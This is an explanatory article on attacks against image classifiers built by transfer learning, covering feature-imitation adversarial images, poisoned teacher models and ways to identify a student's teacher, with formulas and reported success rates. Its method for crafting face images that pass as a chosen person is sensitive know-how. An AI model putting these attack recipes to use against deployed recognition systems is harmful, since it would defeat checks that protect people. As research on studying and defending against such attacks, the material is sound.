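# Misclassification attacks on neural networks built by transfer learning

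## Transfer learning and the ways a model can be made to misclassify

Transfer learning builds a machine-learning model from one that somebody else has already trained. It is common in image recognition, where the model is usually a neural network used as a classifier, which assigns each picture one label from a fixed list, such as the name of a person or the type of a road sign. Training such a network from scratch takes more labelled pictures and more computing than most organisations have. Google's InceptionV3, a 48-layer image classifier, took two weeks to train on eight graphics processors with about 1.28 million labelled images (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2018, *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability*). A company with a few thousand pictures can instead download a network like that and train it a little further on them.

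Transfer learning concentrates risk because many private models are built from a few public ones, which anyone can download. An attacker can study a public model to prepare images that the models built from it will misclassify, or alter it before release so that those models inherit a fault. Wang and colleagues compared this to a flaw in a popular software library, which exposes every program that uses it. They believed theirs was the first extensive study of how weaknesses pass between models in this way.

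### How a customer builds a student

The original network is called the teacher model, and the customer's network is called the student model. Both are stacks of layers, each of which uses stored weights to combine the numbers from the layer before it into new numbers. Training adjusts the weights until the network outputs the right labels. A picture's features are the numbers that a chosen internal layer outputs for it. Early layers detect lines and edges, later layers respond to patterns more specific to the task, and the final layer turns the last set of features into a score for each class.

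Suppose the teacher has N layers. The customer copies the first N − 1 layers, including their weights, and replaces the last one, which is specific to the teacher's classes, with a new classification layer that has one output for each class in the new task. The customer then chooses a number K, freezes the first K layers so that their weights stay the same as the teacher's, and trains the other N − K layers on the new pictures. Freezing works because the teacher's features already contain information useful for the new task. It also reduces the computation and the number of pictures needed for training.

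If K = N − 1, the student is a deep-layer feature extractor, and only the new classification layer learns anything. Its scores for a picture x are then

S(x) = W · T(x) + b,

where T(x) stands for the teacher's features at layer N − 1, and W and b are the weights of the new layer. The customer trains W and b. Everything inside T is the teacher's. A mid-layer feature extractor has a smaller K, so several of the last layers adapt to the new task while the earlier ones stay frozen. In full fine-tuning K is 0: training may change every layer, and the teacher supplies only the starting point.

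Transfer learning lets a customer build an accurate model from few examples. In a simple demonstration, Wang and colleagues took VGG-Face, a public face-recognition network trained on 2.6 million images, and built a student to recognise 65 people from ten pictures of each. The student reached 93.47% accuracy. A network of the same design trained from random weights did little better than guessing, which would be right about once in 65 tries.

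The best method for building a student depends on the task. The same researchers used each of the three methods to build students for four tasks, trying every possible K for the mid-layer method, and measured the students' accuracy on test pictures. In these runs, the face student was trained on 90 pictures per person.

| Student's task | Teacher | Deep-layer feature extractor | Best mid-layer feature extractor | Full fine-tuning |
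|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (65 people) | VGG-Face, 16 layers | 98.55% | 98.00% (K = 14) | 75.85% |
| Irises (1,000 people) | VGG16, 16 layers | 88.27% | 88.22% (K = 14) | 81.72% |
| Traffic signs (43 types) | VGG16, 16 layers | 62.51% | 96.16% (K = 10) | 94.39% |
| Flowers (102 types) | ResNet50, 50 layers | 43.63% | 92.45% (K = 10) | 95.59% |

The usual rule is to freeze more layers when the new task resembles the old one, and the face and flower results fit it. The iris result fits less well, because its teacher was trained on ImageNet, a collection of general photographs, yet freezing nearly every layer still worked very slightly better. This is probably because the iris student had only 16 training pictures per person.

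Customers with little data also have less choice about how many layers to freeze. When Wang and colleagues cut the face data from 90 pictures per person to 50, the deep-layer feature extractor still reached 97.69% accuracy, but a student with two fewer frozen layers fell to 19.1%. This matters for security because an attacker can already inspect every frozen layer of the student, and the customers with the least data are the most likely to freeze almost all of them.

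### What the attacker touches, and when

An attacker can make a student model misclassify by manipulating the images it receives after training, the data the customer trains it on, or the teacher model it starts from.

Attacks on the input come last, once the student has been trained and is running. The attacker changes the picture and leaves the model alone. An adversarial input is one that the attacker has altered slightly so that the model misclassifies it, though a person would usually still see the original. The alteration can also be physical. NIST (2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes printed eyeglass frames that mislead face-recognition systems. The best-known technique against students alters a picture until the features the teacher computes for it resemble those of another picture.

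A targeted attack succeeds only if the model outputs a particular wrong class chosen by the attacker, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class. Someone trying to pass a face check as a particular employee needs a targeted attack. An untargeted attack, which is generally easier, is enough for someone who only wants a camera to fail to recognise them. Researchers report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the misclassification the attacker wanted. A 95% success rate is a much weaker result for an untargeted attack than for a targeted one.

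Poisoning happens before the student model goes into use. In one form, the attacker adds or changes pictures in the customer's training set. *Security of Deep Learning Methodologies* (Rezaei and Liu, 2019) gives a simple example in which the attacker adds pictures of a man named John wearing a special hat, and the finished model then labels anyone in that hat as John. The planted rule is called a backdoor, and the hat is its trigger. Faces without the hat get their usual labels, so an ordinary accuracy test doesn't reveal the backdoor. The attacker needs more control for this kind of backdoor than for an adversarial input. NIST notes that the attacker has to control some of the training data and later also the input that carries the trigger. Other poisoned data makes the model misclassify a few chosen pictures without any trigger.

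The attacker can also tamper with the teacher itself and upload the altered copy as the real one. Rezaei and Liu describe this route too. Checking the customer's own data then reveals nothing, because that data is clean. One altered teacher can reach every customer who builds on it, but the attacker has to get people to download it, and the fault has to survive each customer's later training. Freezing layers helps the attacker because the customer's training doesn't change them, so any fault they contain remains.

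NIST classifies changes to training data as data poisoning and changes to a model's weights as model poisoning. It considers poisoning in general hard to carry out because the attacker needs some control over training. The real incidents it lists involved Microsoft's Tay chatbot, Gmail's spam filter and the VirusTotal malware service. All three kept learning from material that outsiders sent in, and none was an image classifier, so they provide little evidence of how often anyone poisons a student model or its teacher.

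The European Union's AI Act covers the same three routes. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the Act's cybersecurity rule for high-risk systems calls for measures, where appropriate, against manipulation of training data, manipulation of "pre-trained components used in training", and inputs designed to make a model err.

### An open teacher and a closed student

The difficulty of an attack depends on what the attacker can see. An attacker with white-box access knows the model's design and all its weights, and can calculate which small changes to a picture will affect the output most. Wang and colleagues note that such attacks often succeed close to 100% of the time. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and see the model's output, which may be a full set of confidence scores or just a label. Black-box attacks usually work by trial and error. According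 to NIST, recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, though even a few hundred near-identical pictures might attract the owner's attention.

Attacks on transfer learning combine white-box access to the teacher with black-box access to the student. Wang and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the teacher's architecture and weights but not the student's weights or training data, and may send the student as little as one image, the finished adversarial input. They argued that this is realistic because nearly all popular teachers are public, and an attacker could get a private one by posing as a customer of the vendor. They also assumed at first that the attacker knows which teacher the student came from and which layers the customer froze. Vendors often publish this in their instructions, and the researchers later found a way to identify the teacher with a few queries.

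"Black-box" understates what the attacker knows about a deep-layer feature extractor. In the formula above, the attacker has all of T and lacks only W and b. NIST would call this gray-box access, its term for anything between black-box and white-box, and it reserves "white-box" for an attacker who also knows the training data. Rezaei and Liu go further and argue that the layers which produce the features stay close to the teacher's even when the customer retrains the whole student. That seems too general, because full fine-tuning lets every weight move, and how far the weights move depends on how long and how hard the customer trains. Wang and colleagues judged that their flower student differed greatly from its teacher after 150 passes through its data with no layer frozen.

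Transfer learning is easy to confuse with transferability, the tendency of an adversarial input made for one model to fool another. An older method of attacking closed models relies on transferability. The attacker trains a substitute model for the same task, uses white-box methods to make adversarial inputs against it, and sends those inputs to the target. The two models don't need to share any weights.

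In tests by Wang and colleagues, fewer than 0.3% of adversarial inputs made against a teacher fooled its student, although one might expect such inputs to transfer especially well between the two. They made the inputs against the teachers in their four tasks, using a leading white-box attack by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner. The attack could only be untargeted because teacher and student have different classes.

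They attribute this to the attack targeting the teacher's classification layer, the one layer the customer discards. The result covers only one attack method, which looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, so its inputs may have been too weak to keep working once the classes changed. Still, it shows that building a student from a teacher isn't enough to make the teacher's ordinary adversarial inputs work on the student. An attacker who wants to exploit the teacher has to target the layers that the student keeps.

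### Services, libraries and tutorials

In published demonstrations that name Google, Microsoft and PyTorch, researchers tested hosted training services, software libraries or tutorials, and did not necessarily break into the companies' own systems. With a hosted training service, the customer uploads labelled pictures, and the vendor's computers train the model and answer queries to it. A software library is code that customers run wherever they like. A tutorial is a worked example, with sample code, that recommends a teacher and a transfer method, and many customers will copy its settings unchanged.

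In 2018, Wang and colleagues tested student models built by following tutorials for Google Cloud ML, a hosted service, and for two open-source libraries, the Microsoft Cognitive Toolkit and PyTorch (which Facebook first developed). They built even the "Google" student on their own machine, following the same procedure with Google's TensorFlow library, and they attacked no deployed system. The tests therefore apply to students built the way the vendors recommended, but they don't show whether a live service would have noticed or blocked the attack. In the later tests of poisoned pictures on Google Cloud AutoML, by contrast, the hosted service did the training.

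The PyTorch tutorial *Transfer Learning for Computer Vision Tutorial* (Chilamkurthy, 2017) shows how little a customer has to do. It builds a student that tells ants from bees, using about 120 training pictures of each and, as the teacher, a ResNet-18 network trained on ImageNet. A two-line loop freezes every layer, and another line puts in a new final layer with two outputs. In the results on the page, last updated in January 2025, full fine-tuning reaches at best 92.8% accuracy on the validation pictures, and training only the final layer reaches 94.8%. There are about 150 validation pictures, so the difference is roughly three pictures. The ant and bee pictures are also a small subset of ImageNet, so the student's task is very close to the one the teacher was trained on. A beginner who follows the example will find the frozen version slightly more accurate and slightly quicker to train,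 at 28 seconds against 37, and the page doesn't warn that freezing might make the model easier to attack.

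## Imitating a target's internal features, 2015–2018

Wang and colleagues attacked student models by altering a picture of one person until the teacher model's features for it resembled those of a second person. A student that kept the teacher's layers then tends to classify the altered picture as the second person. Researchers in Toronto first tried the underlying method in 2015, on single networks and for reasons unrelated to transfer learning.

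### Matching features instead of labels

Earlier methods for making adversarial inputs started from the output. The attacker chose a wrong label and searched for a small change to the picture that would make the network give it. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2015), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, left labels out of the search. They took a source image and a target image from different classes, and looked for a small change to the source that made one internal layer output almost the same numbers as it did for the target. In symbols, they looked for the image x′ that solves

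minimise ‖φₖ(x′) − φₖ(x_t)‖², subject to ‖x′ − x_s‖∞ < δ,

where x_s is the source, x_t is the target and φₖ(x) stands for the features of x at layer k. The first expression is the squared straight-line distance between two lists of features. The second limits how far any single colour value may move, and the researchers usually set that limit, δ, to 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, describes the method as an altered form of an older attack that worked on the network's output.

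They tried it on 100 random pairs of images with CaffeNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and matched the features at a late layer with 4,096 outputs. CaffeNet gave 95% of the altered images the target's label and none the source's label, although the search hadn't used labels. Several other networks gave the target's label to between 97% and 100% of the altered images.

On average, the alteration cut the distance between the source's and the target's late-layer features to about 12% of the original. The altered features also looked ordinary, so a defender checking that layer for unusual values would find little. In 71% of cases on CaffeNet, the three training images with the most similar features were the same for the altered image and the target.

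Sabour and colleagues could match features almost as closely in an untrained version of CaffeNet with random weights. They suggested that the structure of deep networks may be partly responsible. If so, training a teacher carefully wouldn't be enough to prevent this kind of imitation.

### From one network to a teacher and its student

Sabour and colleagues had full access to the networks they fooled. Transfer learning gives an attacker nearly the same advantage, because the method needs only the weights up to the layer where the features have to match, and those may all be public. In a 2018 poster for the NDSS security conference, *Risks of Transferring Knowledge from Deep Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues applied the method to a face-recognition student that had kept every teacher layer except the last. Their full paper later that year extended it to any frozen layer and to three more tasks.

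The attacker chooses a layer K and solves

minimise D(T_K(x′), T_K(x_t)), subject to d(x′, x_s) < P.

T_K(x) stands for the teacher's features at layer K, and D is again the straight-line distance between two sets of features. d measures how visibly the altered picture differs from the source, and P is the perturbation budget. Besides the teacher, the attacker needs one source picture and one picture of the target. The target picture doesn't have to come from the student's training data, and the teacher need not have been trained to recognise the target. The face data covered 83 celebrities, and Wang and colleagues removed the 18 whom the teacher had already been trained to recognise, leaving 65 for the student.

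It is easy to show why a perfect match must succeed. Let G stand for everything the student does after layer K, so that S(x) = G(T_K(x)). If T_K(x′) = T_K(x_t), then

S(x′) = G(T_K(x′)) = G(T_K(x_t)) = S(x_t).

The student gives both pictures the same scores and so the same label. This holds whatever data the customer trains G on and however long the training lasts, so the attacker doesn't need to know anything about G. To get the intended label, the attacker needs a target picture that the student recognises correctly.

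This argument assumes that information reaches the later layers only through layer K. Some networks, including ResNet50 and InceptionV3, have shortcuts that carry information past several layers. Wang and colleagues point out that the argument still holds for these networks if each block of layers is treated as a unit, because each block takes its input only from the block before it.

### Measuring and limiting the alteration

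A limit on each pixel is a crude guide to what people notice, as Sabour and colleagues acknowledged. Wang and colleagues used structural dissimilarity, or DSSIM, which they chose because it tracks perceived image quality more closely. It builds on a similarity score, SSIM, that multiplies three comparisons between images x and y:

SSIM(x, y) = [(2μₓμᵧ + C₁) / (μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)] · [(2σₓσᵧ + C₂) / (σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)] · [(σₓᵧ + C₃) / (σₓσᵧ + C₃)]

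The three factors compare brightness, contrast and structure. Here μ is the mean pixel intensity of an image and σ is its standard deviation. The covariance σₓᵧ measures how far the two images get lighter and darker in the same places, and the C terms are fixed constants. Identical images score 1. The dissimilarity is then

DSSIM = (1 − SSIM) / 2,

which is 0 for identical images and 1 for images with exactly opposite patterns. A budget of 0.003, the one for faces, therefore requires an SSIM above 0.994. The researchers used a version of SSIM that repeats the comparison at several resolutions, to allow for different viewing conditions.

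DSSIM lets an attacker hide changes where a picture already has a lot of texture. Suppose the attacker adds random noise with a standard deviation of 4 grey levels to a patch of hair whose brightness has a standard deviation of 40. Without the constants, the structure factor is the correlation between the old patch and the new one, or 40/√(40² + 4²), which is about 0.995. On a smooth patch of cheek with a standard deviation of 4, the same noise gives 4/√(4² + 4²), or about 0.71, so it uses up far more of the budget. This fits the group's poster, which reported that most of the alteration ended up in hair and along the edges of faces.

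Wang and colleagues also ran the attack with a limit on total pixel change, set to give a similar targeted success rate. The faces then often had visible "tattoo-like" patterns, while the DSSIM versions looked unaltered. The researchers judged the images themselves and report no test with other viewers. They also chose each task's budget by eye.

To solve the problem in practice, they replaced the strict limit with a penalty:

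minimise D(T_K(x′), T_K(x_t)) + λ · (max(d(x′, x_s) − P, 0))²

While the alteration stays within the budget, the second term is zero and the search only has to match features. Beyond the budget, the penalty grows with the square of the excess. Because these excesses are tiny, the multiplier λ has to be very large before the penalty has any effect. For example, an alteration of 0.004 against a budget of 0.003 gives a squared excess of one millionth. The researchers set λ high enough to enforce the budget tightly.

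Because the attacker has the teacher's weights, a standard optimiser can compute how each pixel affects both terms and adjust all the pixels together. Wang and colleagues ran 2,000 rounds of adjustment for each picture, which took about two minutes on one graphics processor. The search uses only the teacher, so the student's owner sees nothing until the attacker submits the finished picture.

An untargeted attack has no particular target to imitate, yet the search still needs a direction in which to push the features. The researchers therefore gave it five target pictures from different classes and kept the result that came closest to any of them:

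minimise minᵢ D(T_K(x′), T_K(x_tᵢ)), subject to d(x′, x_s) < P.

The attack also succeeds if the student model gives a wrong label that belongs to none of the five pictures. The match to a target's features can therefore be fairly poor, as long as the altered image's features are far enough from those of the source.

### How close the match has to be

With a small budget, the attacker can rarely match the target's features exactly. If the student is a deep-layer feature extractor, its last layer is linear, so one can calculate how much error it will tolerate. The derivation and numbers below are illustrative and don't come from the experiments.

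Let a be the target's class and r a rival class, with weight vectors w_a and w_r in the student's final layer. For the target picture, the student's score for a exceeds its score for r by a margin

m = (w_a − w_r) · T(x_t) + b_a − b_r.

Let e be the error in the imitation, T(x′) − T(x_t). For the altered picture the margin becomes m + (w_a − w_r) · e. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the error can lower the margin by no more than ‖w_a − w_r‖ · ‖e‖. Class a therefore stays ahead of class r whenever

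‖e‖ < m / ‖w_a − w_r‖.

Suppose the margin is 3 and the difference between the two weight vectors, w_a − w_r, has length 2. The target's class then stays ahead of that rival for any feature error shorter than 1.5. An error of exactly 1.5 produces a tie if it points in the worst direction. An error at right angles to w_a − w_r doesn't change the margin, however large the error is.

For a targeted attack to succeed, the target must outscore every rival, so the guaranteed tolerance is the smallest of these limits. If a second rival had a margin of 1 and the same length of 2, the guaranteed tolerance would fall to 0.5. The face student has 64 rivals for each target. The attacker can't calculate the tolerance because the customer's final weights are secret, and can only make the error as small as the budget allows.

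This bound doesn't directly apply to a student with several retrained layers, because those layers come between the imitated features and the final scores and may enlarge a small error.

### Results on four students

Wang and colleagues attacked the most accurate student they had built for each of their four tasks. They chose 1,000 random pairs of source and target pictures for the targeted attacks, and 1,000 source pictures with five targets each for the untargeted ones. All were test pictures that the student had not been trained on and had classified correctly.

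| Task and dataset | Training pictures | Teacher | Frozen layers | Student's accuracy | Budget (DSSIM) | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (PubFig) | 5,850 | VGG-Face | 15 of 16 | 98.55% | 0.003 | 92.6% | 100% |
| Irises (CASIA Iris) | 16,000 | VGG16 | 15 of 16 | 88.27% | 0.005 | 95.9% | 100% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 39,209 | VGG16 | 10 of 16 | 96.16% | 0.01 or 0.005 | 43.7% | 95.35% |
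| Flowers (VGG Flowers) | 6,149 | ResNet50 | 0 of 50 | 95.59% | 0.003 | 1.1% | 37.25% |

The face result is the most impressive because the pairs were random, so many attacks had to match a man's picture to a woman's or overcome large differences in lighting, hair and skin tone. An attacker who can choose a source picture that already resembles the target should do better.

Attacks succeeded less often against student models with fewer frozen layers. The attack on the traffic-sign student almost always caused a misclassification, but it produced the chosen class less than half the time. Targeted attacks on the flower student succeeded about 1.1% of the time.

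The researchers concluded that the transfer method strongly affects the attack. The table alone is modest evidence for this, since each task appears with only one method and the tasks differ in data, classes and budgets. Full fine-tuning doesn't always change a model as much as it changed the flower student. In the group's later tests on vendor tutorials, a briefly fine-tuned student was still easy to fool.

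The paper reports two figures inconsistently. It gives the traffic-sign budget as 0.01 in the main results and 0.005 in the layer-by-layer test, with identical success rates. One of the two is probably a misprint. If 0.01 is correct, the attack did worse on traffic signs than on irises even with twice the budget. The targeted success rate for irises is 95.9% in the main results and 100% in the section on defences, and Wang and colleagues repeated both numbers in their conference slides. At either rate, the iris student is about as vulnerable as the face student.

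### Choosing which layer to imitate

The researchers next attacked each layer in turn, which separated the effect of the layer from differences between tasks. For faces and irises, the attack worked best at layer 15, the last frozen layer. The success rate of targeted attacks on faces stayed above 88.4% at layers 13 to 15, but fell to 1.2% at layer 10 and earlier. For irises, it fell below 40%.

A perfect match at layer 5 would also produce a perfect match at layer 15, so in principle an attacker could target any frozen layer. But early layers detect lines and edges, which are hard to imitate without visibly changing the source image, so a limit on pixel changes makes these layers harder to match. Sabour and colleagues had measured the same difficulty in CaffeNet. With the same pixel limit that cut the late-layer distance to 12% of its original size, they could only cut it to about 66% at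 two early layers.

The traffic-sign student had 10 frozen layers, and the attack succeeded most often when it targeted layer 10. Success fell at earlier layers because their features were harder to imitate. At later layers, the attacker could probably match the teacher's features more easily, but the customer's training had changed those layers, so the teacher's features no longer predicted the student's.

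Attacks on the flower student had low success rates whichever layer the attacker chose, because training had changed every layer. Sabour and colleagues had fine-tuned CaffeNet to recognise photographic styles and attacked the resulting network with full access to its weights. When they tried to match its late-layer features, the search often stopped before finding a close match. They suspected that fine-tuning had distorted the features so that the distance between them was no longer very meaningful. Fine-tuning might therefore hinder imitation even when the attacker knows the new weights, although they only briefly reported failed cases and did not test this systematically.

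An attacker who doesn't know how many layers the customer froze can start from the deepest layer and work backwards, sending the student a few altered pictures at each step. The success rate rises as the attacker approaches the right layer and falls after passing it. This takes more queries than attacking a known layer, which requires sending only one finished picture. Wang and colleagues' method for identifying a student's teacher also includes a quicker way to check whether the student is a deep-layer feature extractor.

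Untargeted attacks on the iris student succeeded nearly 100% of the time at every layer, even where the imitation was poor. The researchers traced this to the student's sensitivity to noise. When they removed a random 2% of the pixels from test pictures, its accuracy fell from 88.27% to 51.93%. The other three students didn't have this weakness. Almost any disturbance could make the iris student misclassify a picture, so its high untargeted rate is weak evidence that the attack imitated internal features. The targeted rate is much better evidence, since random noise would rarely lead to one chosen person out of 1,000.

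### Why ordinary attacks on the teacher failed

The margins above help explain why fewer than 0.3% of ordinary adversarial inputs for the teachers fooled their students. The attack in that test moves a picture just across one of the teacher's class boundaries, which the student doesn't share. If the source picture has a comfortable margin in the student, a small shift in its features doesn't change its label, especially when the shift is in a direction that mattered only for the teacher's classes.

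Measurements by Sabour and colleagues support this explanation. They compared their altered images with ones made by an older attack on the output label, and recorded which of CaffeNet's units were active for each image. At the fifth convolutional layer, 70% of the units active for either the source or its altered version were active for both after the label attack, but only 33% were after feature imitation. At the late layer the shares were 39% and 12%, so the label attack left much more of the source's internal pattern in place. *FDA Feature Disruptive Attack* (2019) raises the same issue about attacks in general, since most target only the output and leave it unclear what happens to the internal features.

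The 0.3% figure is for one particular attack and shouldn't be read as a general rate. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2020) reports that adversarial inputs carry over better between two networks linked by fine-tuning than between two trained independently. This relative finding is consistent with such a low rate, but it suggests that shared weights can help ordinary attacks too. The rate also depends on the attack. On average, other networks misclassified 54% of the images that Sabour and colleagues made by feature imitation on one network, though usually not as the target's class.

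### The price of retraining more layers

A customer could respond by freezing fewer layers, which forces the attacker to imitate earlier features. With little training data, this can greatly reduce the model's accuracy. The face-recognition student, trained on 50 pictures per person, fell to 19.1% accuracy with 13 frozen layers.

The design of the teacher probably explains much of this drop. VGG-Face has 13 convolutional layers followed by three dense ones, and the first two dense layers hold most of the network's weights. Freezing only 13 layers means retraining both of them, here on 3,250 pictures. In the poster's experiment, a network of the same design trained from random weights reached only 42.31% accuracy, even with 90 pictures per person. The paper lists just one training configuration for the face task, so different settings might have recovered some of the lost accuracy. According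 to Wang and colleagues, many software frameworks train only the last layer by default because retraining more layers can reduce accuracy and takes more computation.

The sacrifice might not add much safety either. Imitating layer 13 fooled the original face student more than 88.4% of the time, and a student with 13 frozen layers would still use exactly those features. The researchers didn't attack such a student, and its retrained layers might have reduced the success rate somewhat. The customer would have to retrain six of the 16 layers to force the attacker back to layer 10, where targeted success against faces fell to 1.2%. The traffic-sign student had six retrained layers and about 900 training pictures per class, and 43.7% of the targeted attacks on it still succeeded.

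## Identifying the teacher model and the tests on Google, Microsoft and PyTorch tutorials, 2018–2022

Imitating a target's features works only if the attacker has the teacher model that the student was built from. Wang and colleagues found a way to identify the teacher from the student's outputs, and used it in tests on student models built by following Google, Microsoft and PyTorch tutorials.

The method for identifying the teacher needs a list of candidate models. For common tasks the list is short, because few high-quality pretrained networks are public. Google Cloud ML, for example, offered InceptionV3 and the MobileNet family for image classification.

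### An image that leaves only the bias terms

A student model that uses a deep-layer feature extractor calculates its scores as S(x) = W · T(x) + b, where T(x) is the teacher's features for picture x, W is the student's secret weights and b is its bias terms. If the attacker finds a picture whose features are all zero, the student outputs only b, whatever W is.

Wang and colleagues made separate fingerprint images for each candidate teacher by running the same search as in their attack, with a list of zeros in place of the target's features. Different networks calculate features differently, so a fingerprint image should give all-zero features only in the teacher it was made for.

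The attacker doesn't know b and can't check the scores against it. But the researchers expected a student's bias terms to be close to one another, and this can be seen in its output. A classifier usually converts its scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

pᵢ = exp(Sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Sⱼ).

Nearly equal scores give nearly equal probabilities, whereas the model usually assigns most of the probability to one class when it sees an ordinary picture. The attacker therefore sends the fingerprint images for every candidate teacher and looks for the candidate whose images produce the most even probabilities.

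Wang and colleagues measured evenness with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to describe how unequally people share wealth. For n probabilities that add up to 1, the usual formula is

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |pᵢ − pⱼ| / 2n.

Suppose a student model has five classes and gives them probabilities of 0.19, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.21. The differences within the ten pairs add up to 0.08. The double sum counts each pair twice, which makes 0.16, and dividing by 10 gives a Gini coefficient of 0.016. If one class has a probability of 0.96 and the other four have 0.01 each, four pairs differ by 0.95 and the other six don't differ. The coefficient is then 2 × 3.80 / 10, or 0.76.

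The highest possible value for n classes is (n − 1)/n, which a student model reaches when it gives one class all the probability. That is 0.8 for five classes and about 0.94 for 17.

### The test on seven teachers

The researchers tried the method on seven deep-layer feature extractors, each with a different teacher. Two were the face and iris students from their earlier experiments. The other five recognised 17 types of flower.

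They first checked the assumption about the bias terms by setting the last layer's inputs to zero in each student. The Gini coefficient was then below 0.011 for all seven students. For 100 ordinary test pictures per student, it ranged from 0.648 to 0.999, with a median of 0.941. This median is the highest value possible with 17 classes, so the students probably gave almost all the probability to one class for most pictures.

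Next they made ten fingerprint images for each candidate and averaged the results. The coefficient was at most 0.058 for the student's real teacher and at least 0.443 for every other candidate. They suggested a cut-off of 0.1, well below 0.443. Checking all seven candidates takes 70 queries.

The method also distinguished between two releases of Google's InceptionV3, from December 2015 and August 2016, which have the same design but different weights. The coefficient was below 0.075 for the right release and above 0.751 for the wrong one. An attacker needs to know the release because the feature-imitation search uses the teacher's exact weights.

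The fingerprints failed on students that were not deep-layer feature extractors. The coefficient never fell below 0.839 for the traffic-sign student, which had six retrained layers, or for the fully fine-tuned flower student, even with the right teacher's images. In such students, the second-to-last layer differs from the teacher's, so its outputs don't go to zero.

If every candidate gives a high value, the attacker can't tell whether the list lacks the right teacher or the customer retrained more layers. The misclassification attack is likely to do worse in either case so, as Wang and colleagues point out, an attacker could use the fingerprints to find the most vulnerable students.

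### Students built from the vendors' tutorials

The researchers then followed three tutorials, identified each student's teacher and attacked the student.

| Tutorial | Student's task | Teacher | Transfer method | Gini coefficient for the right teacher | Budget (DSSIM) | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud ML | Flowers (5 types) | InceptionV3 | Deep-layer feature extractor | 0.061 | 0.001 | 96.5% |
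| Microsoft CNTK | Flowers (102 types) | VGG16 | Deep-layer feature extractor | 0.0045 | 0.003 | 99.4% |
| PyTorch | Ants and bees | ResNet18 | Deep-layer feature extractor | 0.004 | 0.001 | 88.0% |
| PyTorch | Ants and bees | ResNet18 | Full fine-tuning | not reported | 0.001 | 87.4% |

The Google result applies to the tutorial's default settings. The sample code froze every layer except the last and had no option to use another transfer method or teacher, so a customer who wanted either had to rewrite the code. The student model reached 89.3% accuracy. The fingerprint for the 2015 release of InceptionV3 gave 0.061, and every other fingerprint gave more than 0.4063.

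The tutorial for the Microsoft Cognitive Toolkit (CNTK) recommended ResNet18 as the teacher and full fine-tuning as the method. Wang and colleagues changed both defaults for their Microsoft student, using VGG16 and a deep-layer feature extractor, which the toolkit also offered. They report no attack on the default student, which they considered similar to their own fine-tuned flower student. The 99.4% result therefore applies to students built by customers who changed the settings.

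That result helps separate the effect of the transfer method from that of the task, since the two varied together in the earlier experiments. The CNTK student and the fine-tuned flower student used the same 102-class dataset, and the attacker had the same budget of 0.003. Targeted attacks succeeded 99.4% of the time against the CNTK student, which had frozen layers, and 1.1% of the time against the fine-tuned one. The comparison isn't perfect, because one student's teacher was VGG16 and the other's was ResNet50. The CNTK student was also less accurate, at 82.25% against 95.59%.

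The attack worked about equally well on both versions of the PyTorch student. Wang and colleagues were surprised by the 87.4% success rate for full fine-tuning and thought the training had probably changed the weights very little. The training lasted only 25 epochs, or passes through the training pictures, and the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step, was low at 0.001.

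A rough comparison supports the explanation that unfreezing a layer gives little protection if training barely changes it. The earlier flower student trained on 6,149 pictures 150 times, or about 920,000 pictures counting repeats, at a learning rate of 0.01. The ant-and-bee student trained on about 240 pictures 25 times, or about 6,000 counting repeats, at a learning rate of 0.001.

The ant-and-bee task was also easy to attack. With two classes there is only one wrong answer, so a targeted attack is no harder than an untargeted one. The 87.4% is therefore best compared with the 37.25% success rate of untargeted attacks on the flower student, which is still much lower.

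The fingerprint test is also easier to pass with two classes. The Gini coefficient is then half the difference between the two probabilities, so a picture passes a cut-off of 0.1 if the student's probabilities for it are split 60 to 40 or more evenly. The measured value of 0.004 means a split of about 50.4 to 49.6, which is much stronger evidence of a match.

### What the researchers did not attack

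The researchers built even the Google student on their own computer, so none of the three tests involved a company's running service. Google advertised the names of customers who had deployed models built by transfer learning, but the researchers did not test those models, for ethical reasons.

Wang and colleagues nevertheless titled this part of their conference slides "Attack in the Wild". A deployed system might add obstacles that a local copy lacks, such as compressing uploaded pictures or returning only a label, without the probabilities needed for the fingerprint.

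Before publishing, the researchers shared their findings with machine-learning and security researchers at Google, Microsoft and Facebook. They don't report how the companies responded. They also released their code, models and datasets.

### Identifying a teacher from labels alone

A method that needs only the student's top label came from Chen, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Teacher Model Fingerprinting Attacks Against Transfer Learning*. They used pairs of pictures. For each candidate teacher, the attacker takes an ordinary photograph x and searches for a second picture x′ with almost the same features:

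minimise ‖T_K(x′) − T_K(x)‖.

The search starts from a plain grey picture and runs for 30,000 rounds. Unlike in the misclassification attack, x′ doesn't have to look like anything in particular, so the result often resembles abstract noise. The attacker keeps the pair only if the candidate teacher gives both pictures the same label.

The attacker then sends both the photograph and the noise to the student. If the student uses this teacher's layers, it should give them the same label, whatever its own classes are, but there is no particular reason for the labels to match if the student comes from another teacher. The attacker chooses the candidate with the highest proportion of matching pairs.

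A student whose outputs were uniformly random over c classes would match on about 1/c of the pairs. Chen and colleagues therefore gave no answer unless the best proportion of matching pairs reached 1.5/c or 0.3, whichever was larger. The threshold is 75% for a student with two classes and 30% for one with five or more.

The tests used 126 students, one for each combination of seven teachers, six tasks and three designs for the newly trained layers. The teachers, all trained on ImageNet, were DenseNet121, MobileNetV2, ResNet18, VGG16, VGG19 and two versions of AlexNet with weights from different providers. The tasks ranged from telling dogs from cats to recognising 100 kinds of object. The photographs came from a public dataset unrelated to the students' training data.

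With 100 pairs per candidate, the method named the right teacher for all 126 students. It needed far fewer pairs to do well.

| Pairs per candidate | Total queries for seven candidates | Correct answers out of 126 | Answers accepted under a stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 50 (39.7%) | 0 |
| 5 | 70 | 106 (84.1%) | 0 |
| 10 | 140 | 120 (95.2%) | 32 |
| 20 | 280 | 123 (97.6%) | 97 |
| 50 | 700 | 126 (100%) | 125 |
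| 100 | 1,400 | 126 (100%) | 126 |

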